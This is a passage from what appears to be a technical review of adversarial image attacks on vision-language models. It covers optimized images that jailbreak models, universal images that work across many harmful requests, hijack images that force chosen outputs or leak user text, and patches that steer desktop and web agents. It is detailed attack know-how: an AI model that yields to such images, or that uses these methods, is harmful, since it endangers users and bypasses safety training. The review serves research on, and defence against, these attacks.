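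Niu and colleagues counted some responses that don't answer the request as successes. They sorted successful attacks into three types: harmful content that directly answers the request, a mixture of partial answer and image description, and repetition or rephrasing of the request. Repeating the request is enough to match the restating prefix. In their best test on InstructBLIP, with images optimized on other models, the attack succeeded for 33% of requests. Direct harmful content accounted for 6 percentage points, mixed responses for 17 and repetition for 10. On MiniGPT-v2 the attack succeeded for 59% of requests, with 25 points from direct harmful content and 19 from repetition.

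Automatic judges can greatly overstate the success of an objective that produces many empty agreements. On Gemma-2, existing judges reported success rates of up to nearly 40%, while Zhu and colleagues' own labels gave 10%. The errors came from counting incomplete and unfaithful responses as successes, never direct refusals.

### Several acceptable answers

If an image overfits to one phrase, the attacker can supply several. In the multi-answer version of their attack, Rahmatullaev and colleagues drew the target at random from a set of affirmative responses at every step. With K responses, the loss for a question q is on average

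L_multi(x) = −(1/K) · [log p(a₁ | x, q) + … + log p(a_K | x, q)]

The responses were written independently of the questions, so any response could appear with any question. The idea is that an image that makes many different responses that agree to a request more likely has to affect something they have in common, not one string of tokens. The table compares the two versions on SafeBench, a benchmark of harmful requests.

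| | Phi-3.5-Vision | Llama-3.2-Vision | Qwen2-VL | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.9% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 18.5% |
| Image, one target phrase | 20.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 43.2% |
| Image, several target responses | 93.4% | 65.0% | 72.9% | 87.3% |

The rate of unsafe answers rose on all four models, by between 17 and 73 percentage points. Even the image optimized for a single target phrase did more than make the model say that phrase. On Llama-3.2-Vision, writing the phrase into the answer by hand produced 14.7% unsafe answers, while the image produced 48.3%.

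These gains may be overstated, though. The judge, Llama Guard, received only the response without the request, so it could flag an unsafe text that answered a different question. Its ratings also differed most from those of SafeBench's own jury protocol on Phi, the model with the largest gain. In a comparison of the two judges, Llama Guard classified 16.07% of Phi's responses as unsafe, while the jury classified 3.83% as unsafe. The paper describes the targets as affirmative phrases in one place and as malicious answers in another. If some of them contained harmful wording, a model could score as unsafe just by reproducing them.

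Zhu and colleagues also use several prefixes, but they add up the probabilities before taking the logarithm:

L_any(x) = −log [p(a₁ | x, q) + … + p(a_K | x, q)]

(Their version optimizes text in place of the image x.) Suppose there are two acceptable prefixes, and one image gives them probabilities of 0.90 and 0.01, while another gives them 0.45 each. Under L_any the losses are 0.09 and 0.11, so the two images are about equally good, as they should be if either prefix will do. Under L_multi the losses are 2.36 and 0.80. The multi-answer loss therefore heavily penalizes an image for relying on one phrase, even if that phrase nearly always appears. This makes the optimization harder, but it may also explain the benefit, if relying on one phrase leads to empty agreement.

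Zhu and colleagues had uncensored language models write candidate prefixes. They kept those that led the target model to a complete answer when written into its response, and to which the model already assigned fairly high probability. With these prefixes, GCG's success rate on Llama-3 rose from 16% to 70%. Prefixes could be selected the same way for image attacks, since this changes only the target text.

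### Accepting words of similar meaning

Cross-entropy gives no credit for a near miss. If the target is "Sure" and the model is about to write "Certainly", the loss is as high as if it were about to write "Sorry". Cui and colleagues replace cross-entropy in their attack, UltraBreak, with a loss computed from the language backbone's token embeddings. At each position t they average the embeddings e(v) of all tokens v in the vocabulary, weighted by the model's probabilities:

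μ_t = Σ_v p_t(v) · e(v)

The loss then measures the angle between this average and the embeddings of the target tokens:

L_sem(x) = (1/T) · Σ_t [1 − cos(μ_t, Σ_{j≥t} w_{t,j} · ẽ_j)]

Here T is the length of the target, ẽ_j is the embedding of its j-th token with a little random noise added, and the weights w_{t,j} add up to 1 for each t.

Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions, with "Sure" at (1, 0), "Certainly" at (0.9, 0.436) and "Sorry" at (0, 1). The target is the single word "Sure", and the model gives it a probability of 0.05. The semantic loss without noise is 0.09 if the remaining probability all goes to "Certainly" and 0.95 if it all goes to "Sorry". The cross-entropy is 3.0 in both cases.

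The weights also make the loss tolerant of changes in word order. At position t, the comparison includes later target tokens, so an answer that leaves out or rearranges a word isn't penalized at every position after that. An attention formula gives more weight to the tokens most similar to what the model is about to write, and a temperature setting controls how widely the weight spreads. At zero, only the current token counts, and the model learned to open with exactly "Sure". At moderate values, related openings also became more probable. At very high values, the optimization overfit in a different way, drifting to irrelevant outputs that happened to give a low loss.

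The formula compares single tokens, so it captures meaning only roughly. For example, a sentence and its negation can share nearly all their tokens. An attacker who wants to imitate a behaviour more closely can instead optimize the image to match the full distribution of outputs that another prompt produces.

Cui and colleagues tested the effect of the loss by removing it. They optimized images on Qwen2-VL with 50 training requests, then tried them on 315 other requests from SafeBench (not the benchmark of the same name that Rahmatullaev and colleagues used) and on a second benchmark, AdvBench. The last two columns give the average for four other models that were not used in the optimization.

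| | Qwen2-VL, SafeBench | Qwen2-VL, AdvBench | Other models, SafeBench | Other models, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial image | 15.87% | 10.19% | 40.79% | 25.48% |
| Cross-entropy | 72.38% | 57.69% | 55.80% | 40.15% |
| Semantic loss, no attention weights | 68.25% | 47.50% | 57.54% | 41.83% |
| Full semantic loss | 81.59% | 72.69% | 71.83% | 57.64% |

The full loss beat cross-entropy in every column. Without the attention weights, it did worse than cross-entropy on Qwen2-VL itself, so tolerance for similar words was not enough alone. The first row is high for the other models because the attack also rewords each request and instructs the model to begin with a set phrase, and the researchers kept this text when they removed the image. On SafeBench, LLaVA-1.6 complied with 92.06% of the reworded requests without the image and 88.25% with it.

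The optimization for all of the last three rows also randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled the images and penalized rough textures. Cui and colleagues argue that these constraints make the loss surface uneven and that the semantic loss smooths it, and their plots of the loss around partly optimized images fit that explanation. Without the constraints, the semantic loss gave 89.84% on Qwen2-VL with SafeBench. The ablation has no row for cross-entropy without the constraints, so it doesn't show whether the semantic loss helps an attacker who has the model's weights and doesn't need the constraints.

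### Predicting whether the attack will work

Xu, Wei and colleagues (2025) use no target text in *Probabilistic Modeling of Jailbreak on Multimodal LLMs*. A model samples its answers, so the same input can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. They therefore define an input's jailbreak probability as the share of harmful answers over infinitely many attempts, and estimate it from a limited number.

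To turn this into a loss, they first trained a predictor. They paired each harmful request in a training set with the same photograph of a panda, had MiniGPT-4 answer 20 times, and used GPT-4 to label each answer safe or unsafe. They then attached a small network to each of MiniGPT-4's 40 layers and trained it to predict the share of unsafe answers from the layer's internal vectors. The attack, called JPA, holds the predictor and the model fixed and changes the image to minimize

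L_JPA(x) = (j(x, q) − 1)²

where j is the predicted jailbreak probability.

This is the closest substitute to the ideal loss because it targets whether the answer succeeds, without requiring particular wording. It might generalize to new requests because the predictor learned from many requests and many kinds of answer. But the predictor is itself a neural network, so an optimized image could raise its output without changing what the model writes. Xu and colleagues checked the actual answers, five per request, on a held-out test set.

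With the clean panda image, 51.54% of MiniGPT-4's answers were unsafe. JPA raised this to 79.92%, using a single image for all requests and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Qi and colleagues' corpus attack, which Xu and colleagues call VAP, raised it to 63.40%. Of the 48.46% of answers that were safe with the clean image, JPA made more than half unsafe and VAP about a quarter.

VAP had a budget of 255/255 (in effect no limit) and 5,000 steps against JPA's 1,000, so JPA's lead can't come from a larger change to the image. But JPA's predictor was trained on requests from the same dataset as the test requests, with labels from GPT-4, which also judged the test. VAP's image was optimized using 66 insults unrelated to that dataset or to GPT-4. Some of JPA's lead may therefore come from better training data or from how GPT-4 judges responses, rather than from a better form of loss.

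The claim that JPA is much more efficient also omits preparation time. At the reported 3.05 seconds per step, JPA takes about 51 minutes to make an image, while 5,000 steps of VAP at 4.67 seconds each take about six and a half hours. But generating the 20 answers per training request took about four hours on eight GPUs before JPA could start. An attacker would save computing time overall only by making several images with the same predictor.

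The quality of the predictor clearly matters. Xu and colleagues trained versions on 5, 20 and 40 answers per request, and used either the networks at all 40 layers or only the one at the last layer. The success rate ranged from 62.78% with 5 answers and the last layer to 81.13% with 40 answers and all layers. Five answers give a very noisy label: when the researchers estimated the jailbreak probability of one input ten times in this way, the results ran from 0% to 80%. They also combined the two objectives by starting JPA from an image that VAP had already optimized, and the rate rose from 63.40% to 90.51%. (They built an image-and-text version of JPA as well.)

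### Which comparisons are like for like

Success rates from different papers are weak evidence of which objective is best, because the papers use different models, requests and judges. Comparisons within one paper are more useful, but only some of them hold everything except the objective constant.

| Comparison | Same model | Same budget | Same judge | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" with and without context (Rando and colleagues) | yes | yes, no limit | yes | length of the target |
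| One phrase and several responses (Rahmatullaev and colleagues) | yes | unclear | yes | possibly harmful wording in the targets |
| Cross-entropy and semantic loss (Cui and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes | nothing reported |
| Corpus and semantic loss (Cui and colleagues) | yes | no | yes | training data, steps, wording of the requests |
| Corpus and predictor (Xu and colleagues) | yes | no | yes | training data, steps |

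The budget in the second row is unclear because Rahmatullaev and colleagues give ε only as a range from 0.1 to 0.5 (about 26/255 to 128/255) and don't say which value they used for each objective. The third row is the cleanest test, although it covers images optimized on only one model. None of these studies tested all six objectives on one model with the same training requests, budget and number of steps, and with a judge that receives the request and rejects empty agreement.

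## One image for many harmful requests

An attacker can optimize a universal image once and reuse it with many harmful requests, instead of repeating the computation for each one. Qi and colleagues point out that such an image could also spread over the internet, and people with no technical knowledge could then use it.

An image's universality over requests is its attack success rate when the same image is paired with every test request and none of those requests were used to optimize it. Universality is therefore a matter of degree, and like any other attack success rate, it needs to be compared with a clean-image baseline.

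Universality over starting images is a separate property. A fixed pattern of pixel changes, δ, has it if the pattern jailbreaks the model when added to many different pictures. This matters when the attacker can't choose the picture, for example if malicious software alters whatever photographs a user uploads.

### Why summing the loss helps

The usual way to get a universal image is to add up the losses for several training requests. If ℓᵢ(x) is the loss for request i, then L(x) = ℓ₁(x) + … + ℓ_N(x), and the gradient of the sum is the sum of the gradients. Suppose there are three requests and the attacker looks at two pixels:

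| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Sum | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative for pixel A | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.6 | brighten |
| Derivative for pixel B | −0.9 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.2 | darken |

Brightening pixel A helps with all three requests, so their contributions add up. Brightening pixel B helps a lot with request 1 but hurts the other two more in total, so minimizing the summed loss darkens it. Over hundreds of steps, the image accumulates changes that work for many requests, while those that help with only one tend to cancel.

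The logarithm in each loss also heavily penalizes an image that works on most requests but fails on a difficult one. For example, an image that gives the three target texts probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001 has a summed loss of about 7.1. The loss is about 3.6 for an image that gives each text a probability of 0.3, even though its average probability is half as high.

Evaluating every loss at every step takes a lot of compute, so attackers usually evaluate a random sample of them instead. Over many steps, this pushes the image in roughly the same direction as the full sum would.

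The sum measures success only on the training requests. An image for MiniGPT-4 has about 150,000 adjustable values, which might be enough to make the model comply with each of 25 requests in an unrelated way. Only a test on new requests can rule this out.

### The first demonstration

Qi and colleagues first demonstrated a universal image in 2023, using the image they had optimized on the derogatory corpus. They tested MiniGPT-4 on 40 instructions in four categories and judged the outputs by hand. The table compares the results for a photograph of a panda with those for the adversarial image made with no limit on pixel changes.

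| Category | Instructions | Subject in the corpus? | Panda photograph | Adversarial image | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attacks | 13 | yes | 26.2% | 78.5% | 71% |
| Disinformation | 9 | no | 48.9% | 91.1% | 83% |
| Violence and crime | 15 | no | 50.1% | 84.0% | 68% |
| Hostility to humanity | 3 | yes | 20.0% | 63.3% | 54% |

(The instruction counts are inferred from the percentages. With ten responses per instruction, these are the numbers that fit, and they add up to 40.)

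The corpus contained no disinformation or instructions for crimes, yet the image cut failures in those categories by about the same proportion as in the two that the corpus covered. Even among identity attacks, the model's output targeted groups that the corpus never mentioned, including religious groups and people with disabilities.

The baseline rates are very high, though. Across all 400 responses, MiniGPT-4 produced the harmful content about 40% of the time with the baseline panda image and 82% with the adversarial image. For disinformation and violence, the model already complied about half the time, so the adversarial image didn't have to overcome consistent refusal. The effective sample is also smaller than 400, because the ten responses to each instruction tend to succeed or fail together. The figures for hostility to humanity depend on only three instructions.

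Qi and colleagues also ran a larger automated test. They gave MiniGPT-4 the opening messages of the 1,000 conversations rated least harmless in a public collection of attempts to provoke a chatbot. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 9.4% of the responses with a clean image and 23.2% with the unconstrained adversarial image. A toxicity classifier flagged 7.8% with the clean image and 21.0% with the adversarial one, and a reward model gave low scores to 36.3% and 48.2%, respectively.

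All three measures rose by 12 to 14 percentage points, far less than the 42 points in the hand-judged test. The automatic raters may explain much of the gap, since Qi and colleagues warn that they miss a lot of harmful text. The 40 instructions may also have suited the attack unusually well. Some of the flagged responses were on subjects far from those in the corpus. The moderation service found instructions for self-harm in seven of the 1,000 responses with the adversarial image and in none with the clean one.

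### Training on 25 requests

Niu and colleagues optimized an image on 25 requests from AdvBench and tested it on 100 others. They sorted the benchmark's 500 or so requests into eight categories, such as drugs, cybersecurity and firearms, and drew the 25 at random from all eight combined. They mention 300 unseen requests when describing the method, but the experiment used 100. The image started as uniform grey, with no limit on how far it could change. For comparison, they also optimized separate images for individual requests.

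| | One image per request | Universal image, 25 training requests | Universal image, 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 with a Llama-2 backbone | 77.5% | 88.0% | 92.0% |
| The same, with the image placed after the text | 78.0% | 88.0% | 93.0% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 77.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% |

The universal images did no worse on new requests than on the training requests. Two of them did better, which Niu and colleagues emphasize, but with 25 training requests, the difference between 88% and 92% is one request.

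These results have no clean-image baseline, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Niu and colleagues also count responses that merely repeat or rephrase the request as successes, so the 92% includes any such responses. They report how common these were only for images carried over to other models.

Surprisingly, a universal image beat images made for a single request. In principle, it can't reach a lower loss on a request than the best image for that request, because the universal image is itself one of the candidates. Either the single-request optimizations stopped at poor solutions, or they reached a low loss and the model still gave no harmful answer. Niu and colleagues conclude that harmful requests are closely related, which makes them easier to solve together. Alternatively, training on several requests may prevent overfitting, since an image can't satisfy 25 different targets by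 forcing one string of words.

### One perturbation for many pictures

Niu and colleagues then tried the harder task of finding one pattern of changes that works on different pictures. They collected 30 pictures for each of the eight categories from a web search, and minimized a loss summed over pictures x_j as well as requests q_i:

L(δ) = −Σ_j Σ_i log p(a_i | x_j + δ, q_i)

The researchers built up a single pattern, δ, to be shared across images. At each step, they computed the smallest further change that would push one of the training images towards a jailbreak, and added it to δ. No value in δ could exceed a limit, ε.

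The researchers made a separate pattern for each category, using 250 combinations of 25 requests and ten pictures. They tested each pattern on five requests and ten pictures from the same category.

| Category | MiniGPT-4, training | MiniGPT-4, test | MiniGPT-v2, training | MiniGPT-v2, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs and explosives | 73.6% | 38.0% | 17.6% | 12.0% |
| Drugs | 25.6% | 4.0% | 34.0% | 14.0% |
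| Self-harm and suicide | 9.2% | 0.0% | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 32.0% | 6.0% | 8.4% | 8.0% |
| Physical assault | 46.4% | 18.0% | 64.0% | 12.0% |
| Terrorism | 4.8% | 4.0% | 43.6% | 6.0% |
| Stock market and economy | 30.4% | 18.0% | 61.6% | 20.0% |
| Firearms | 39.6% | 4.0% | 62.4% | 38.0% |

The average success rate fell from 33% in training to 12% in testing on MiniGPT-4, and from 37% to 15% on MiniGPT-v2. Niu and colleagues describe this as a certain degree of universality over images, which is generous because there is no clean-image baseline. Some of the lower test rates might be no higher than the rate at which the model ordinarily complies.

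The perturbation performed poorly even on its training set, so poor generalization is only part of the problem. The limit on δ makes the task harder, and δ also has to work on top of whatever each picture contains. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. It also doesn't separate the effect of new requests from that of new pictures, because the test changed both at once. With only five test requests per category, one request that worked with all ten pictures would add 20 percentage points, so the ranking of the categories means little.

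### How many training requests are enough

Rando and colleagues varied the number of training requests on Chameleon. They trained on up to 20 requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and tested on 80 others. As in their comparison of prefixes, they used two smooth approximations of the step that turns an image into tokens.

| Training requests | Embedding approximation | One-hot approximation |
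|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 31.3% | 27.5% |
| 10 | 72.5% | 53.8% |
| 20 | 72.5% | 51.3% |

With the embedding approximation, an image optimized for a single request worked on 25 of the 80 new requests, compared with two without an attack. Summing the loss over several requests is therefore not the only reason an image works on new ones, but optimizing for ten requests instead of one more than doubled the success rate. Increasing the number from ten to 20 did not raise it further.

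With the embedding approximation, adding the extra ten requests for the second image lowered the share of refusals from 16.3% to 10.0% but left the share of harmful answers unchanged.

With the embedding approximation, the universal image did about as well as separate images for each test request, which succeeded 70.0% of the time. With the one-hot approximation, the universal image succeeded only 53.8% of the time, compared with 71.3% for separate images. The advantage that Niu and colleagues found for universal images therefore does not always hold. A universal image still takes far less computation, since one optimization replaces 80.

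The 72.5% also applies only to a modified copy of Chameleon. In tests with one image per request, Rando and colleagues switched off the embedding approximation so the model processed images normally, and the success rate fell from 70.0% to zero. The one-hot images still succeeded 47.5% of the time. An attacker running the model privately can leave the approximation on, but someone sending an image to an ordinary installation can't.

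### Four later models

Rahmatullaev and colleagues made universal images for four models, most of them newer than those in the 2023 experiments. Their training questions were all unrelated to the picture, and their test set, SafeBench, contains harmful queries covering 23 risk scenarios. Without an attack, between 1.9% and 18.5% of answers were unsafe, depending on the model. The version of the attack with several target responses raised that share to between 65.0% and 93.4%.

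This is stronger evidence than the 2023 test on MiniGPT-4 because the baselines are much lower. However, the no-attack rates come from asking the questions without a picture. SafeBench also supplies pictures, which its designers chose to provoke unsafe answers without optimizing any pixels. With these, the rates were 16.1% on Phi, 28.9% on LLaVA-1.5, 19.7% on Qwen2-VL and 20.4% on Llama. Having a picture at all may account for some of that rise. An ordinary photograph would have been a better control, although it would be very unlikely to close a gap of 45 points or more.

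The choice of training questions could also have inflated the results. Rahmatullaev and colleagues wrote the harmful questions to cover the 13 hazard categories of Llama Guard, the model that later judged the answers. Like the concerns about this judge in the previous section, this mainly affects the exact rates, because the increases are so large.

They also optimized some images on three models at once by summing the models' losses. With a single target phrase, an image optimized on Phi, Llama and LLaVA together produced 83.3% unsafe answers on Phi and 90.7% on LLaVA, compared with 20.5% and 43.2% for images optimized on each of those two models alone. With several target responses, the joint images generally did worse than the single-model ones, reaching only 54% to 69% on Phi. Varied training conditions may keep an image from overfitting to one phrase, in which case extra models would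 help when there is only one phrase but mostly add difficulty when the targets are already varied. The same effect could explain why training on 25 requests beat training on one.

Cui and colleagues tested their UltraBreak image on their version of SafeBench, on AdvBench, and on the 1,680 requests in MM-SafetyBench. The table compares this image with the one they optimized on the derogatory corpus.

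| Qwen2-VL | No attack | Corpus image | UltraBreak image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench, new requests | 18.41% | 0.95% | 81.59% |
| AdvBench | 0.38% | 0.38% | 72.69% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 26.19% | 5.42% | 57.26% |

The corpus image failed on all three models, so the method that first produced a universal image does not work on every later model. The UltraBreak image worked on all three, though the models' answers were not always good. The AdvBench responses averaged 0.45 on StrongREJECT, an automatic evaluator that scores from 0 to 1 how specific and convincing a harmful answer is, compared with 0.00 without an attack.

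Cui and colleagues included open models from 2025 in their main comparison, such as Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.1V, but they attacked those with the image made on Qwen2-VL, which dates from 2024. This tests how well the image transfers, and it could understate what an attacker could do by optimizing directly on the newer models.

### Shared refusals or similar requests

Universal images might work because the model handles refusal in much the same way for every harmful request. If requests about fraud and violence trigger the same internal signal, an image that suppresses the signal for one will suppress it for the other. Alternatively, the test requests might be so similar to the training requests that a high score requires little generalization.

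On Chameleon, an image trained on one request worked on nearly a third of 80 others, which supports a shared mechanism because a single request can't cover all their subjects. Rando and colleagues also used ten requests to estimate a single direction in the model's internal vectors. Removing it produced harmful answers to 73.8% of the test requests, close to the 72.5% achieved with an image. The experiment on the derogatory corpus also supports a shared mechanism, because the training material contained no requests and so similar wording can't explain the success.

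Most of these studies drew their training and test requests from a single list. Many AdvBench requests are short commands to write, create or explain something, so a random split puts near-duplicates in both sets. An image could score well by making the model answer such commands with "Sure, here is", without changing how the model responds to other kinds of request, such as a question in the middle of a long conversation.

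Tests on a second benchmark should expose this problem. When requests were reworded in the same way with and without the UltraBreak image, the image raised the attack success rate by 66 percentage points on SafeBench, the source of its training requests, and by 62 on AdvBench. The small drop suggests that the attack doesn't depend on the subjects in the training set. But the rewording turns every request into a demand for a list of steps and tells the model how to begin, so the wording stayed similar across the benchmarks even where the subjects changed.

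Other results do show a loss. The UltraBreak image added only 31 points over the plain requests on MM-SafetyBench. In the same experiment, Wang and colleagues' method, which optimizes a text suffix together with the image, scored 97.78% on SafeBench but 70.00% on AdvBench and 54.76% on MM-SafetyBench.

The content of the training text also affects what the model writes. When Qi and colleagues had MiniGPT-4 continue their 1,225 toxicity prompts, the unconstrained image raised the share of identity attacks from 2.7% to 17.4%, but raised the share of sexually explicit text only from 12.2% to 14.6%. If the image only switched off refusals, there would be no obvious reason for the increase to be concentrated on the subject of its training text. The image seems to have made the model both less likely to refuse and more inclined to write insults.

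The evidence partly supports both explanations. A shared mechanism more naturally explains why the images generalize at all, while test requests that resemble the training requests probably inflate the highest scores. A cleaner test would leave entire subjects and styles of request out of the training set. Niu and colleagues could have trained on seven of their eight labelled categories and tested on the eighth, but they mixed all eight for the universal image. Their 92% is therefore best taken as the rate for other AdvBench requests. For requests from elsewhere, the 57% on MM-SafetyBench is probably a better guide, at least for Qwen2-VL.

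## Images that force outputs chosen by the attacker

An image hijack makes a vision-language model behave as the attacker has chosen, whatever the user types. It suits the attacker that Carlini and colleagues described, a malicious third party who targets an honest user. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the person typing usually wants the forbidden answer.

Unlike a jailbreak, a hijack may not have to overcome any refusals. Safety training does not discourage a model from recommending a website, for example. The recommendation is harmful because the attacker chose the website and the user, or software acting for the user, may act on it.

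Jain and colleagues classify the two kinds of attack separately in their survey. Of the 65 studies they tabulated, 21 mainly aim to defeat safety training and 14 to control the model's behaviour.

### Behaviour Matching

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Image Hijacks*, introduced a general method for making such images, which they call Behaviour Matching. They describe the target behaviour as a function B that assigns an output to every user message q. If the attacker wants a fixed sentence, B(q) is the same for every message. If the attacker wants to steal what the user typed, B(q) contains q itself. With N sample messages, the loss is

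L_BM(x) = −[log p(B(q₁) | x, q₁) + … + log p(B(q_N) | x, q_N)]

Niu and colleagues' loss for jailbreaks has the same form and differs mainly in the messages. For the attacks on honest users, Bailey and colleagues used Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 everyday instructions generated with an OpenAI model. They optimized each image for up to 12 hours on one GPU, picked the best version using 100 instructions outside the training set, and tested it on another 1,000.

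Testing on new instructions matters more for some behaviours than for others. New messages pose little extra difficulty for an image that forces a fixed sentence, because the image only has to make the model ignore the user. But an image that makes the model copy the user's message can't contain that message in advance, so it has to trigger the language backbone's ability to copy text. The model then has to put the copy in the right place.

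### Prompt Matching

Bailey and colleagues' second method, Prompt Matching, optimizes an image to change a model's outputs as a written instruction would, so the attacker no longer needs to include the instruction. This helps with behaviours that are easy to request but tedious to write out as examples. For instance, an attacker who wants a model to answer every question as if the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome can optimize the image using a short instruction instead of writing thousands of suitable answers.

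In 2023, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues tried the obvious approach of adjusting the image until its vectors matched those of the written prompt. Bailey and colleagues report that this did not bring the vectors close enough to affect the model's behaviour much, and that their own informal tests had the same result. The obstacle was the modality gap, the tendency of image and text vectors to occupy separate regions of the space. An image's vectors can therefore remain far from a sentence's even after optimization.

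Bailey and colleagues matched the outputs instead. They first ran the model with an ordinary picture and the written prompt in front of each instruction q, and recorded the probability b(v) of every token v at every position t of the answer. Then they removed the prompt and optimized the image to reproduce those probabilities:

L_PM(x) = −Σ_q Σ_t Σ_v b_{q,t}(v) · log p(v | x, q, y_{<t})

Here y_{<t} is the sequence of earlier tokens in the answer given with the prompt. The loss at each position is lowest when the two probability distributions are identical.

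The recorded distributions are soft targets. A hard target would keep only the text of the answer, and most of the information would be lost, because most instructions have nothing to do with the Eiffel Tower. Asked for the capital of the United States, the model answers "Washington" with or without the prompt. The prompt may still change the probabilities slightly, though, as in this invented example:

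| Next token | Probability without the prompt | Probability with the prompt | Push from hard target | Push from soft target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Washington" | 0.97 | 0.90 | +0.03 | −0.07 |
| "Rome" | 0.01 | 0.08 | −0.01 | +0.07 |
| All others | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

With cross-entropy loss, the push on a token's score equals its target probability minus its current probability. The hard target makes "Rome" slightly less likely, the opposite of the prompt's effect. The soft target makes "Rome" more likely, so even an unrelated question provides useful information about the prompt. Bailey and colleagues cite the same finding from knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns from the full output probabilities of a larger one.

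The training set also included 30,000 requests for the model to repeat its previous sentence, made up of ten phrasings copied 3,000 times each. The answers depend directly on the wording of the prompt, so these requests may have supplied much of the training signal.

Prompt Matching also penalizes an image that changes answers the written prompt would leave unchanged. This would make the hijack harder to notice than one that always replies with the same sentence.

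### Four behaviours on one model

Bailey and colleagues tested four behaviours on a version of LLaVA with LLaMA-2-13B-Chat as its language backbone. The table gives the highest success rate across the perturbation budgets they tried and the rate with no limit on the perturbation.

| Behaviour | Test | What counts as success | Ordinary image | Best within a budget | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
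| Exact string | 1,000 new instructions | the output matches the chosen sentence exactly | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Leaking the user's text | 1,000 new instructions | a valid call to an email function, with the user's text in the body | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| Jailbreak | 100 new harmful requests | a reasonable effort to do what was asked | 4% | 92% | 64% |
| False fact | 20 new questions | an answer consistent with the tower being in Rome | 0% | 70% | 85% |

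The results for the first two behaviours are the most convincing because the tests were large, a program could check the answers, and the model never produced the target output with an ordinary picture. The criterion in the first test was strict because the target sentence directed the user to a website, and one wrong character in the address would have made it useless. The leaking test allowed extra words in the body of the email, but an answer failed if it changed the name of the email function.

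Bailey and colleagues repeated the leaking attack from five randomly chosen photographs, replacing the email call with random dictionary words around the user's text. The average success rate was 90%. However, these tests only required the model to copy the user's instruction. An assistant with access to someone's mail could have thousands of words of private text in its context, and copying all of that correctly is harder.

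The ideal target for the jailbreak would be the same model's output before safety training. An attacker may not have that version, so Bailey and colleagues used AdvBench requests, with answer openings that restate each request as the targets, and judged the test answers by hand. The success rate fell to 64% when there was no limit on how much the pixels could change, probably because the image overfitted and made the model agree to requests without fulfilling them, as Zhu and colleagues found in text attacks.

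With the false-fact image, the model answered that the Tiber runs beside the Eiffel Tower, although the prompt had mentioned only Rome and the Colosseum. The answers to all the test questions depended on the tower's location. The image seems to have conveyed the premise that the tower is in Rome, which the backbone combined with its existing information about Rome.

The written prompt scored 100% on these questions and the image scored 85%, so the image reproduced most of the prompt's effect. But there were only 20 questions, and the image's true rate could plausibly be between about 64% and 95%. Bailey and colleagues also tried only one prompt, which is weak evidence for their claim that the method works for arbitrary prompts. The Eiffel Tower is an easy case, since its location affects many answers and the model has a lot of information about both cities.

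Two other studies from 2023, one by Bagdasaryan and colleagues and one by Schlarmann and Hein, had also forced models to output chosen strings. Bailey and colleagues call both studies concurrent with their own and write that neither clearly showed the string still appearing when the user's message changed. This matters for a hijack because an attacker who has to guess the user's exact words has little control. In their comparison table, however, Bailey and colleagues credit Bagdasaryan and colleagues with quantitative results across different messages.

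### Agents that read the screen

An agent is a model connected to software that carries out what the model writes. Agents that operate a browser or desktop usually work in a loop. The software takes a screenshot, the model writes the next action as text, and a parser turns that text into a click, a keystroke or a command. An image that controls the text can therefore control the action, if the text is in a format the parser accepts.

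Bailey and colleagues imagined such an assistant, but later researchers attacked working ones. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (*MIP against Agent*, 2025) put adversarial patches into a desktop background and a social media post to make a Windows agent write a harmful program. Wang, Bloch and colleagues (*EnvInjection*, later renamed *WebInject*, 2025) changed the pixels of whole web pages so that an agent would click at a chosen point. Liu, Sun and colleagues (*AgentHijack*, 2026) tried to make desktop agents run a terminal command after seeing a patch on a technical web page. Han, Li and colleagues (*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, 2026) altered one picture in a list of products or services so that the agent would choose that listing.

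In the main results below, the attackers had the weights of every model they attacked, and all the models were open.

| | Agent | Models | What the attacker controls | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aichberger and colleagues | Windows agent doing everyday tasks | Llama-3.2-Vision (11B) | about a seventh of the screen | the model writes the whole program exactly | 100% on new tasks and screens |
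| Wang and colleagues | web agent on 712 pages | five, up to 11B | the page's source code | the model writes a click at the chosen coordinates | 96–98% |
| Han and colleagues | web agents shopping and booking | six | one listing picture | the browser clicks the attacker's listing | 91.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | desktop agents doing simple terminal tasks | five, up to 9B | a patch of 700 by 500 pixels | the computer's files or services change as intended | 20.3% |

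The rates look very different, but the studies also used different criteria. The first two scored what the model wrote, Han's group scored what the browser did, and the AgentHijack study scored what happened to the computer.

### From the picture to the model

An agent's software can alter a picture before the model receives it. Wang and colleagues found that the monitor's colour profile, which adjusts colours for a particular screen, was enough to defeat a naive attack. When they optimized changes on the screenshot and added them to the page's original pixels, the success rate was zero on all five models. The colour conversion has no usable gradient, so they trained a neural network to imitate it for each type of monitor and backpropagated through that network.

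In the Windows agent, a separate program called a screen parser draws numbered boxes around buttons and icons and writes a description of each. The parser has no usable gradient either. Aichberger and colleagues ran it once, optimized the patch on the screenshot with the boxes already drawn, and kept the patch clear of them. They checked regularly and found that the altered pixels never changed the parser's boxes.

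### New tasks and new screens

An agent's model receives more than the user's message. The Windows agent's text input was about 4,000 to 6,000 tokens long and included general instructions, a record of previous steps and the parser's descriptions. The rest of the screen also changes.

Aichberger and colleagues first optimized each patch for one task on one screen. When the model always picked its most probable token, these patches worked on 57% to 100% of new tasks but on no new screens. They then optimized each patch over every combination of 12 tasks and 12 screens. This took up to 28,000 steps, compared with at most 3,000 before, and the patches worked on all the new tasks and screens they tried. When the software sampled tokens at random, the success rates were between 75% and 90%.

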